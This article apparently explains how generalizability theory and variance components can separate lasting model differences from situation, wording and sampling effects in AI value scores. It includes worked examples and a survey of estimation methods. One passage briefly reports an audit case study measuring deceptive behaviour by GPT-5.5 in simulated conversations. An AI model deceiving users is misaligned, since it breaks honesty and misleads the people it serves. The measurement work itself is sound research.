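# Variance decomposition and generalizability theory for measuring the values of AI models

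## Value scores for language models and the sources of their variation

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to follow an input called the prompt. Researchers ask these models value-laden questions and use the answers to compute a *value score*, a number meant to measure how strongly a model favours a value such as security, benevolence or tradition. Generalizability theory is a statistical method from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. It divides the variation in test scores among its sources and estimates how much testing a dependable conclusion requires. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s for tests of people. Value scores are a new application for the method because they depend on the model and also on the particular question, its phrasing, the surrounding task and chance.

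In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from value surveys, including how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. They kept the question the same but used thirty versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a question. Every version told the model to answer as a human being, but the tone was neutral, friendly or combative, and the wording varied slightly ("average" or "typical", "person" or "individual"). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer under 25 of the 29 alternative versions than under the reference version. The typical change was modest, with a standard deviation of 1.23 points. The count probably overstates the effect of phrasing alone, because a combative tone is arguably more than a rewording.

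Models' answers also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between pairs of countries on traits such as which has cooler people or which is more democratic. They posed the choice either as a bare question or within a writing task, such as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For each of six traits, they compared every pair of these contexts. Claude's choices differed significantly in 33 of the 60 comparisons, the most of any of the five models. On "more democratic", a trait for which standard indicators exist, its choices differed in eight of the ten comparisons.

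The same prompt can produce different answers because a model usually draws each next word at random from a set of likely ones. Nguyen and Ahmad could not measure this variation for Claude because Anthropic's interface gives no control over the random seed. They recorded zero variation and treat that as a lower bound. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this variation for factual questions. When the open model Qwen-3 8B answered the same question twice, its answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time if the wording was identical and 17.2% of the time if the wording changed. These percentages may not carry over to value questions, which have no correct answer.

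### Four kinds of value instrument

Most value scores come from questionnaires that psychologists and sociologists wrote for people. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which in its current form distinguishes 19 values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave its 57 items, three for each value, to six models. One item for benevolence describes a person who thinks it is important to look after the people close to them. The model rates how much it is like this person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The value score is the average of the three ratings minus the average of all 57, which removes any general tendency to give high or low ratings. A model that rates the three benevolence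 items 6, 5 and 6 and averages 4.5 over the whole questionnaire would score 5.67 − 4.5 = 1.17 on benevolence. In preliminary trials, Rozen and colleagues found that the patterns in the answers stayed consistent under minor changes of wording, so the instability in Nguyen and Ahmad's example does not occur with every questionnaire and model.

The World Values Survey, which interviews people in many countries, is another common source of items. The question about homosexuality comes from this survey tradition. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 questions from the survey to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in seven languages. Researchers can compare a model's answers to such questions with those of national samples. Refusals limit this comparison because they yield no score. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1-8B declined to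 answer the items on homosexuality and abortion under all thirty system prompts.

A dilemma describes a situation in which two values conflict and asks what should happen. In the Moral Machine format, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and the score is the proportion of cases in which the model spares, for example, the larger group. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests on models, lists several studies with this format alongside older instruments such as the Defining Issues Test, which uses moral dilemmas to assess moral reasoning. Researchers can also turn survey items into scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) bases behavioural scenarios on ten survey-based markers, such as trust in other people, and rescales the probability of the model's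 answer to the range of the original item. On a scale from 1 to 10, a probability of 0.5 becomes 5.5.

Forced pairwise choice avoids rating scales, which models apply inconsistently. The model sees two options and must pick one; an item might set one life saved in one region against three lives saved in another. After many such choices the researcher fits a utility scale, usually with a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility *u* and a variance σ², and it predicts how often the model will choose A over B:

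P(A over B) = N[(u_A − u_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

N is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two utilities are equal, the formula implies that the model chooses A half the time, and if A's utility is higher by the square root in the denominator, 84% of the time. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues applied this procedure to 500 outcomes and 23 models, found the resulting preferences highly coherent, and treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. This treatment would group choices that change systematically with the task together with choices that change by chance.

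Finally, a researcher can let the model write freely and have a judge, either a person or another model, score the text. For example, a user might ask whether to accept a job abroad or stay near a sick parent, and the judge would rate how far the reply favours achievement over care for the family. This resembles actual use more closely than a rating scale does, but the score also depends on the judge. Ye and colleagues report that value profiles from questionnaires frequently differ from those in open-ended interactions, so a high questionnaire score for benevolence is weak evidence about the advice a model will give.

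### True score, error and variance

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average, and is calculated as the average of their squared distances from it. Scores of 3, 5 and 7 have an average of 5, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so Claude's 1.23 points correspond to a variance of about 1.5. Psychometricians prefer to work with variances because, unlike standard deviations, the variances of uncorrelated sources add up to the total.

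Classical test theory, the older account of measurement error, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E. The true score is the average that a person would reach over endlessly many independent administrations of the test. If error is unrelated to the true score, then

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E), and reliability = Var(T) / Var(X).

Averaging *k* independent answers divides the error variance by *k*. This formula is enough for a test with one kind of error, but value scores have several kinds of error, and the formula does not show which kind of additional answer to collect.

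In an invented example, a large number of models answer two questionnaires, A and B. In both, single answers have a variance of 1.00, with 0.40 from stable differences between models and 0.60 from error. In questionnaire A, the error consists of 0.50 from models reacting differently to different situations, 0.05 from their reacting differently to different wordings, and 0.05 from sampling randomness. In questionnaire B, situations contribute 0.05, wordings 0.05, and sampling randomness 0.50. A researcher can collect at most ten answers per model.

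| How the ten answers come about | Remaining error variance, A | Remaining error variance, B |
|---|---|---|
| One situation, one wording, ten runs | 0.555 | 0.150 |
| One situation, ten wordings, one run each | 0.510 | 0.105 |
| Ten situations, each in its own wording, one run each | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Classical theory, with its single error variance of 0.60, predicts 0.06 in every cell, which is correct only where each answer comes from a new situation. Writing and checking new situations takes work, whereas running the same prompt again costs almost nothing. With questionnaire B, re-running is a sensible way to save work, because it removes three quarters of the error. With questionnaire A, it removes less than a tenth, and the researcher gets a very precise measurement of how each model reacts to one situation.

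Under the classical approach, a researcher can estimate reliability by giving the same test twice or by comparing two parallel versions of it, but each such study counts something different as error. If the researcher runs one prompt of questionnaire A twice, only sampling randomness differs between the runs, and the reliability is 0.95. If the second run uses a new situation in a new wording, the reliability is 0.40. Both figures are correct, but they refer to different true scores, and classical theory has no rule for choosing between them.

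Nguyen and Ahmad partly separate the sources. For each model and question, they estimate one standard deviation across random seeds and another across system prompts, add the two as a deliberately cautious upper bound, and divide the sum by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Because they do this separately for each question, a model's particular reaction to one situation never counts as noise. This is reasonable for a claim about that question, but it leaves out what may be the largest source of error in a claim about the model's values in general.

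### Facets, objects and universes

Generalizability theory begins with a decision about what the score should stand for. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module first published in 1992, explains the vocabulary with an investigator who wants to measure writing ability. People write essays on set topics, and raters mark them. The people are the *objects of measurement*, because the scores should distinguish between them. The topics and the raters are *facets*, which are sets of similar conditions under which a measurement can take place. The investigator wants to draw conclusions about how people would do over all the topics and raters she would accept, not just the three topics and two raters she uses. The full set of acceptable topics and raters is her *universe of generalization*, and a person's average over that set is their *universe score*.

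The universe score takes the place of the true score, but the investigator has to specify the universe, and Brennan stresses that this choice is the investigator's own. One researcher may accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another may be interested in high school teachers, and one researcher's results need not be relevant to the other.

The terms apply fairly easily to language models. Suppose a company wants to know which of several models gives the most weight to care for others when users ask for personal advice. The models are the objects of measurement. Situations, wordings and repeated samples are facets, as are judges if the answers are free text. The universe of generalization might be all requests for personal advice in English, in any ordinary phrasing. Another company that serves users in seven languages has a different universe, and the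 same model may have a different universe score in it. Neither company can observe a universe score, because that would require testing a model on every possible request. They infer it from a sample of conditions, and the practical problem is to estimate how far off the inference could be.

In Brennan's example, the facets contribute very unequally to error. Differences in how people respond to particular topics have a variance of 0.15, differences in how particular raters see particular people have a variance of 0.04, and the remainder, which the design cannot break down further, has a variance of 0.12. When the aim is to rank people, three topics with two raters give an error variance of 0.09. One topic with six raters also takes six ratings per person, but by the same arithmetic it gives about 0.18. The investigator should therefore ask for more essays before she hires more raters, which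 she can know only by estimating the components separately.

### Origins of the theory

Cronbach, an American educational psychologist, came to measurement through an interest in Thurstone's work on attitudes. In 1951 he published coefficient alpha, a formula for the reliability of a test, according to the report page for *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004). Alpha yields a single number, and it became popular partly because the test has to be given only once. While preparing a handbook on measurement, Cronbach grew dissatisfied with the ideas behind such numbers. He thought the true score was poorly defined, and he worried that a catch-all error term hid systematic variation that a tester would want to know about.

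The statistical tools for dividing the error term into parts already existed. R. A. Fisher had developed the analysis of variance, which attributes variation in an experiment to different factors, and Cyril Hoyt, Robert Ebel and others had brought related methods into testing before 1955. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces generalizability theory to technical reports of 1960 and 1961, which Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam revised into three journal articles, each with a different first author. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) dealt with a single facet and described their work in the title as a liberalization of reliability theory. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam then took up scores that depend on several facets, in a paper published after Rajaratnam's death in 1963.

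Cronbach, Gleser, Harinder Nanda and colleagues (1972) later gave the full treatment in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. By then the theory also covered profiles of several scores per person, which most value questionnaires produce. Brennan warns against equating the theory with analysis of variance, which experimenters use mainly to test whether an effect exists. Generalizability theory estimates how large each source of variation is and relates it to a universe that the investigator has specified.

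Does the variation in language models' value scores come from lasting differences between models, or from the situations, wordings, tasks, samples and judges of a particular test? And how many situations must a test include before a conclusion about a model would hold for a new set of situations?

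## Splitting scores into variance components

To find out how much of the variation in value scores comes from lasting differences between models, a researcher needs several models and several situations, and every model has to answer in every situation. The analysis treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = grand mean + model effect + situation effect + residual

X_ms = μ + ν_m + ν_s + ν_ms,r

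The grand mean μ is the average over all models and situations. The model effect ν_m is the difference between a model's own average and the grand mean. The situation effect ν_s is the corresponding difference for a situation, so it is positive where models in general score high. The residual is whatever these three terms leave over. As Brennan points out, the equation requires no normal distribution. The effects are differences from averages over randomly sampled models and situations, which makes them uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

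σ²(X) = σ²_m + σ²_s + σ²_ms,r

The three terms on the right are the variance components. They describe single answers, not averages over a questionnaire.

The residual has a double subscript because it mixes two things when each model answers each situation only once. Suppose a model usually scores 6 for care but scores 3 in a situation where other models score as high as usual. The model may give less weight to care in situations of this kind, for example when the person in need is a stranger, which would be an interaction between model and situation. Or it may have happened to produce an unusual answer and would score 6 if the researcher ran the prompt again. The researcher can't tell which explanation is right from a single answer.

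### A table worked by hand

In the following invented data, three models answer in four situations.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Model C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Model A's score of 8 in situation 1 is the sum of the grand mean of 4, a model effect of +2, a situation effect of +1 and a residual of +1. The other eleven scores break down in the same way.

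The next step is to square the effects and add them up. The model effects are 2, 0 and −2, and each occurs in four scores, so their sum of squares is 4 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 32. The situation effects are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and each occurs in three scores, so their sum of squares is 3 × (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 6. The squares of the twelve residuals add up to 16. The three sums add up to 54, which is also the sum of the squared distances of all twelve scores from the grand mean.

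We divide each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of effects that can vary freely, to get a mean square. The three model effects must add up to zero, so only two can vary freely. By the same reasoning, the four situations have three degrees of freedom and the residuals have 2 × 3 = 6.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
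| Models | 32 | 2 | 16 | (16 − 2.67)/4 = 3.33 |
| Situations | 6 | 3 | 2 | (2 − 2.67)/3 = −0.22 |
| Residual | 16 | 6 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The subtraction in the last column is necessary because chance alone makes averages differ. Each model's average contains four residuals, so the three averages in this table would differ even if the models had identical universe scores. The averages 6, 4 and 2 have a variance of 4 (dividing by the two degrees of freedom). Subtracting the residuals' contribution, 2.67/4 = 0.67, leaves 3.33 as the estimate of σ²_m. The formulas in the table do the same calculation, multiplied by four.

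The estimates imply that models' universe scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and that the residual for a single answer has a standard deviation of about 1.6. But three models are very few to base these estimates on. *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), a review of the theory's development, gives a formula for the sampling variance of an estimated component. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance between models, 3.33, is about 4.0, which is larger than the estimate.

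### Negative estimates

A variance is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so the estimate of −0.22 for situations cannot be right. It comes from subtracting the variance expected from the residuals alone, 2.67/3 = 0.89, from the variance of the situation averages (5, 4, 4 and 3), which is 0.67. The averages happen to be closer together than they would typically be by chance.

Negative estimates are common in small studies. If situations had no effect and scores were normally distributed, a study with three models and four situations would give a negative estimate about 55% of the time. If the true situation component were 0.5, the estimate would still be negative about 38% of the time. A negative estimate is therefore weak evidence that situations make no difference. Shavelson and Webb review simulations in which negative estimates were frequent when a facet had few conditions,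 such as five.

A negative estimate can also mean that the equation does not suit the data. For example, a model's centred scores on the 19 values of the Portrait Values Questionnaire always add up to zero. If a researcher analysed all 19 values together, as though they were 19 situations, every model would have the same average, and the estimate for models would be negative however much their values differed. Analysing each value separately avoids this problem.

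When a negative estimate comes from ordinary sampling error, Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing it with zero and using the zero in any later calculation that involves the component. This is still the usual practice. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets negative estimates to zero before calculating any summary coefficients. Shavelson and Webb point out that the researcher then in effect adopts a simpler equation without the component, and that the corrected estimates are biased. Because negative estimates are raised to zero and positive ones stay as they are, the average over many studies is too high. Printing the original −0.22 next to the zero is better, because anyone who combines several studies can then use it.

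### Wordings and repeated samples

If the researcher also phrases each situation in several ways and runs each prompt several times, the equation becomes longer:

X_mswr = μ + ν_m + ν_s + ν_w + ν_ms + ν_mw + ν_sw + ν_msw + ν_r

| Component | What a large value means for a value score |
|---|---|
| Model, σ²_m | Some models favour the value more than others, averaged over all situations and wordings |
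| Situation, σ²_s | Some situations bring out the value more strongly in all models |
| Wording, σ²_w | Some phrasings raise the score for all models and in all situations |
| Model × situation, σ²_ms | Which model favours the value most depends on the situation |
| Model × wording, σ²_mw | A phrasing raises some models' scores and lowers others', whatever the situation |
| Situation × wording, σ²_sw | A phrasing matters in some situations and not in others, for all models alike |
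| Model × situation × wording, σ²_msw | A model reacts in its own way to one phrasing of one situation |
| Repeated sample, σ²_r | Answers to an identical prompt differ |

Interactions can be as large as the differences a study is meant to measure. Shavelson and Webb report a study of twenty disaster survivors, in which two interviewers questioned each survivor and two raters scored the anxiety in each interview. Differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84, and the interaction between survivor and interviewer had a variance of 1.82. The interviewers' general tendency to obtain higher or lower scores contributed only 0.49. The main problem was that the two interviewers disagreed about which survivors were anxious, and calibrating them to the same average would not have removed it. The equivalent for language models would be a set of situations that are equally demanding on average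 but produce different rankings of the models.

A study can estimate a variance component separately only if it varies the corresponding condition. The following table shows what happens when it doesn't. In every design in the table, several models answer the same prompts.

| What the study varies | What its estimate for models contains | What its residual contains |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | σ²_m + σ²_ms + σ²_mw + σ²_msw | σ²_r |
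| Wordings only | σ²_m + σ²_ms | σ²_mw + σ²_msw + σ²_r |
| Situations only | σ²_m + σ²_mw | σ²_ms + σ²_msw + σ²_r |
| Situations and samples | σ²_m + σ²_mw | σ²_r |
| Situations and wordings | σ²_m | σ²_msw + σ²_r |
| Situations, wordings and samples | σ²_m | σ²_r |

A study that only re-runs one prompt has a small residual and looks very precise, but its estimate for models includes each model's reaction to that prompt, as with questionnaire A in the earlier example.

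Re-running the prompts in the three-model table would separate sampling randomness from the rest of the residual of 2.67. If repeated answers to the same prompt had a variance of 1.00, the remaining 1.67 would be the interaction between model and situation, plus σ²_msw if there was only one wording. If repeated answers had a variance of 2.50, nearly all of the residual would be sampling randomness.

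*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes this distinction explicit. Messing's equation has one term for differences between repeated calls with identical settings and another for the interactions of three or more conditions that he does not list individually. He also requires all versions of the wording to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode, since otherwise they may not measure the same thing.

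The number of variance components grows quickly with the number of facets, from three with one facet to seven with two and fifteen with three. Repeated samples add one more. The essay-scoring study had 300 writers, two tasks, six programs that turn text into numbers and four procedures that turn those numbers into a grade. That made 14,400 scores, but only one per combination, so the study could not separate the four-way interaction from random error.

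The meaning of a variance component also depends on which quantity a study has decomposed. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate classroom transcripts on seven aspects of teaching, and fitted an equation of the same form with transcripts, aspects, models and prompts. They applied it to the squared difference between a model's rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, not to the ratings themselves. A large model component in such an analysis would mean that some models' ratings are further from the measure of learning than others. It would not show that the models apply different standards, because two models can be equally wrong in opposite directions.

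### Crossed and nested designs

The designs so far are crossed, meaning that every model answers every situation and each wording occurs with every situation. Brennan writes this as m × s, read "models crossed with situations". In a nested design, each model has its own situations. This is written s : m and read "situations nested within models". It can happen when a company samples real conversations, because the users of one model do not ask the same questions as the users of another.

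If the twelve scores in the table above came from twelve different situations, four per model, the rows would still have averages but the columns would be meaningless. The researcher could calculate only the variance within the rows, which is 22/9 = 2.44. This equals the sum of the two components that the crossed analysis separates, −0.22 + 2.67, because nesting merges σ²_s with the residual. An especially demanding situation affects only the model that received it in a nested design, whereas in a crossed design it affects all models and does not change their order.

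Depending on how the researcher produces them, wordings may be crossed with situations or nested within them. A standard opening such as "How justifiable is the following?" can precede any situation, so a crossed design is possible. If someone paraphrases each situation individually, the wordings are nested, because the third paraphrase of one situation does not correspond to the third paraphrase of another. The analysis then cannot separate σ²_w from σ²_sw, or σ²_mw from σ²_msw. Repeated samples are always nested within prompts, because the second run of one prompt has no special connection with the second run of another.

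Some facets are nested by nature. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, for example, each item belongs to only one value. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used a similar design, in which each of two types of writing had its own two tasks, while the thirty writers and all the raters were crossed with both types. The study estimated a separate set of seven variance components for each type, an approach that would also suit a questionnaire with several values.

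According to Shavelson and Webb, Cronbach and colleagues recommended crossed designs for most studies that estimate variance components, because only crossed designs allow researchers to estimate all of them, but noted that nesting can be useful because it provides more degrees of freedom for some estimates. The recommendation is easier to follow with language models than with people, because a model does not get tired and, if each prompt starts a new conversation, does not remember the previous question. Researchers can therefore usually give every situation to every model.

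### Ways of estimating the components

Calculating variance components from mean squares is the oldest method and still the most common one in generalizability theory. The Python package *GeneralizIT* (2024) automates it. The method's main advantage is that anyone can follow how the result is calculated. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a published comment on a paper by the statistician Andrew Gelman, makes this point and contrasts the method with likelihood and Bayesian methods, which can be a "black box" in complex problems.

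The method works well only if the data are complete. Shavelson and Webb explain that when some combinations have more answers than others, the sums of squares no longer add up to the total, and that there are several ways to adjust them but no clear reason to prefer one. Value tests often have gaps because models refuse some questions. A researcher can delete whatever is incomplete, but this can also discard a lot of usable data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, dropped one of its six models from the analysis of variance components because that model was missing one benchmark.

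Restricted maximum likelihood works even when some scores are missing. It finds the variance components that make the observed data most probable, usually assuming that all effects are normally distributed. "Restricted" means that it accounts for the averages being estimated from the same data; ordinary maximum likelihood does not, so it tends to underestimate the variances. When the data are complete and mean squares give no negative estimates, the two methods give the same results. In the three-model table the results differ slightly because restricted maximum likelihood does not allow negative variances. It sets the situation component to zero and uses the variation between situations to help estimate the residual.

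| Method | Models | Situations | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squares | 3.33 | −0.22 | 2.67 |
| Mean squares, negative estimate set to zero | 3.33 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | 3.39 | 0 | 2.44 |

Messing applies this method with lme4, an R package in which the researcher writes each component as a term such as (1|item) or (1|item:model).

Bayesian hierarchical models start with a prior distribution for each variance component, which expresses how plausible different sizes are before any data are collected, and combine it with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. The prior excludes negative variances, so the estimates cannot be negative, and the posterior directly shows how uncertain each component is. Cronbach and colleagues called for the systematic use of Bayesian statistics as early as 1972, and Shavelson and Webb quote Melvin Novick's 1976 remark that generalizability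 theory is "Bayesian in everything but a formal sense".

With few models, the data contain too little information to settle the variance components, so the choice of prior can change the estimates considerably. Shavelson and Webb describe a Bayesian procedure by Fyans from 1977, which in effect divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom plus two. For the three-model table, this lowers the mean square for models from 16 to 8 and the residual mean square from 2.67 to 2. The model component then falls from 3.33 to (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5, before any correction for the negative situation estimate.

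*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework and software package of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The framework is designed for data in which repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subject area, and subject areas by broader domain. Its central feature is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a group with few answers towards the average of the other groups. How far the estimate moves depends on a variance component that measures how much the groups generally differ. Luettgau and colleagues argue that partial pooling keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per group, where t-tests become unreliable.

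In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical analysis places overall performance midway between the two domains, with a wide interval that covers both. In a value test with 20 dilemmas about family and 200 about politics, the politics dilemmas would likewise dominate a plain average. Luettgau and colleagues chose rather narrow priors for some of the standard deviations. This matters little for two averages based on thousands of answers, but an estimate of the variance between domains would depend heavily on the prior because there are only two domains.

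*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of answers from the data. In a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. The comparison concerns capabilities rather than values. The researchers also implemented the methods in HiBayES themselves, so independent confirmation would be useful.

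No estimation method can make up for a design that lacks the necessary comparisons. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) chose a Bayesian analysis for public leaderboards of AI agents, where many combinations of model, task and supporting software are missing. They warn that a prior will produce an estimate even where the data contain no relevant comparison. If one group of models answers only questions about family and another answers only questions about politics, a difference between the groups could be due to the models or the questions, and the posterior distribution will mostly reproduce the prior. Mean squares are sufficient for a complete table of ratings, and restricted maximum likelihood is a reasonable default if there are refusals. A Bayesian analysis is worth the extra work when the data are sparse or consist of yes/no answers, preferably with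 a second prior as a check.

### Yes/no answers and the log-odds scale

Many value tests record a choice between two options, which researchers code as 1 or 0. One approach is to apply the equation to these numbers or to proportions of them. The study of safety scores used 80 proportions, one for each combination of model, benchmark and supporting software. On this *probability scale*, the components refer to how often a model chooses an option, so they are easy to interpret.

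However, proportions become compressed near 0 and 1. A model that already chooses an option 95% of the time cannot increase by twenty points. The *log-odds scale* removes this limit by replacing the probability p with ln[p/(1 − p)]. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98 correspond to log-odds of about 0, 1, 2 and 4. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% by 23 percentage points, but raises a probability of 95% by only about three.

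Analysts working on the log-odds scale assume a continuous tendency behind each answer. The model answers "yes" if this tendency plus a random term is above zero. The random term follows a logistic distribution with variance π²/3, or about 3.29, which analysts use as the residual variance. This value is a convention that sets the unit of the scale, not an estimate from the data. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the residual variance also has to cover the interaction of model, task and software, because the leaderboards rarely contain two runs of the same combination.

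The same data therefore give different shares on the two scales. Suppose models differ in log-odds with a variance of 1, and chance is the only other source of variation. On the log-odds scale, models account for 1/(1 + 3.29) = 23% of the variance. On the probability scale, the share also depends on the average answer, because the variance of a yes/no answer does. The same differences in log-odds account for about 17% of the variance if the average model says "yes" half the time, but only about 7% if the models are centred on log-odds of 3, so that about 93% of all answers are "yes".

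Even on the log-odds scale, the residual variance can be defined in more than one way. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, list an alternative that depends on the average probability and is never below 4. Using it would reduce the 23% to 20% or less. They advise using one or the other, and a report of variance shares has to state which.

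An interaction can also be present on one scale and absent on another. Suppose model A's log-odds of choosing an option are 0 in one situation and 2 in another, and model B's are 2 and 4. The models differ by 2 in both situations, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. In probabilities, A chooses the option 50% and 88% of the time and B 88% and 98%, so the difference shrinks from 38 percentage points to 10, and there is an interaction between model and situation. Whether the models react differently to the two situations therefore depends on whether one cares about how often they choose the option or about an underlying strength of preference.

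Messing repeated one of his analyses on the log-odds scale, using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Differences between questions remained the largest source of variance, at about 71% compared with 72% before, but the combined share of the three prompt terms rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. These are shares of the variance of an overall average, so they can't be compared with shares for single answers. They suggest that a source that dominates on one scale will usually dominate on the other, but that a small source's share can easily double.

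Medical statisticians, who have used the log-odds scale for longer, add several cautions. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion*, a study for planning malaria trials, cites Harvey Goldstein and colleagues' condition that the yes/no outcome must plausibly reflect an underlying continuous variable. This seems reasonable for a choice between two values but less so for a refusal triggered by a fixed filter. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* explains that a share on this scale is not the correlation between the actual answers and should not go directly into a sample size calculation. According to *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare*, adding an explanatory variable changes the unit of the whole scale, because the residual variance stays fixed at π²/3. If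 the model component changes when a researcher adds persona to the equation, that change alone does not show that personas explain part of the difference between models.

The probability scale is better for stating how often models will act in a certain way. The log-odds scale suits comparisons in which many answers are close to 0% or 100%.

### Variance components, η² and distance-based R²

Many studies instead report η² (eta squared), the sum of squares for a source divided by the total sum of squares. For the three-model table, η² is 59% for models (32/54), 11% for situations (6/54) and 30% for the residual (16/54). With the negative estimate set to zero, the shares of the variance components are 56%, 0% and 44%.

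The situations' averages differ in the table, and η² attributes 11% of the variation to them, although the differences are no larger than chance would produce. η² does not correct for chance, so every source's share includes some of the residual variation. η² also depends on the size of the study. With components of 3.33 for models, 0 for situations and 2.67 for the residual, the expected η² for models is about 57% with four situations and 47% with forty, even though the models are the same.

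η² describes the particular models and situations in the study, while a variance component estimates how much a larger set of them would differ. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, draws a related distinction between the *finite-population* variance of the tested conditions and the *superpopulation* variance of all the conditions they might represent. The second is the more uncertain of the two. In his reply to the comments on the paper, Gelman, in *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, notes that it is inherently difficult to estimate from only five conditions. If a researcher is interested in three particular models and the four situations she tested, a description of these is all she needs. For a conclusion about other situations, she needs the variance components, because only they show how the error would shrink if she tested more.

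Research on prompt wording also uses distance-based R², which extends the same calculation to answers that are not single numbers, such as texts or whole profiles of values. The researcher squares the distance between every two answers, and R² is the share of this squared distance that a grouping accounts for. For ordinary scores, R² equals η². The twelve scores in the table have a total sum of squares of 54, of which 22 lie within models, so R² for models is 1 − 22/54 = 59%. R² therefore has the same limitations as η². An R² of 10% for wording in one study is not the same finding as a variance component of 10% for wording in another, and researchers cannot use R² to work out how many wordings a future test would need.

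## Deciding what is measured and what is error

The reliability of a score depends both on the sizes of the variance components and on which of them count as real differences and which count as error. That classification depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw, and can't be determined from the data alone. Suppose a model gives much less weight to care for others when the system prompt tells it to act as a debt collector. This reaction adds error to the measurement for someone who wants to know how the model behaves in general, but it is the main finding for a debt collection company that is about to use the model.

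*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft procedure for auditing AI systems. It requires researchers to state their claim before they report a number, by defining the concept, the unit that receives a score (such as a whole conversation), the population of these units, and the quantity they want to estimate. In a case study on deception, GPT-5.5 behaved acceptably in 82% of 120 conversations with a simulated user. The population was the set of conversations that this test design would produce, but a reader who sees the 82% will more likely think of the conversations that real people have with GPT-5.5. When a different model played the user, the rate rose above 90%, whereas repeating the conversations with the original simulated user gave between 82% and 87%.

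### Three claims about values

Many claims about the values of language models, such as an unqualified "Model A gives more weight to honesty than model B", are about a model across all its uses. The universe of generalization for such a claim includes every situation, wording, language, task and persona in which people might use the models, and the score should be an average over all of them.

A company that builds a tutoring program needs a narrower claim. The program always uses the same system prompt, language and tutor role, so the company doesn't need to know how the models would behave as debt collectors. Pupils' questions still vary, and the company cannot test them all.

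A social scientist may instead tell a model to answer as a retired farmer or a young nurse, hoping the answers will resemble those of such people. The personas are then the objects of measurement. If the scientist wants the method to work with any model, the choice of model becomes a facet.

| Source of variance | Claim about a model in all its uses | Claim about a model in one product | Claim about personas, with any model |
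|---|---|---|---|
| Models differ on average | Signal | Signal | Shifts all personas alike |
| Personas differ on average | Shifts all models alike | Absent, because there is one persona | Signal |
| Models react differently to personas | Error | Signal, for the product's persona | Error |
| Models or personas react differently to situations | Error | Error, within the product's range of situations | Error |
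| Answers to an identical prompt differ | Error | Error | Error |

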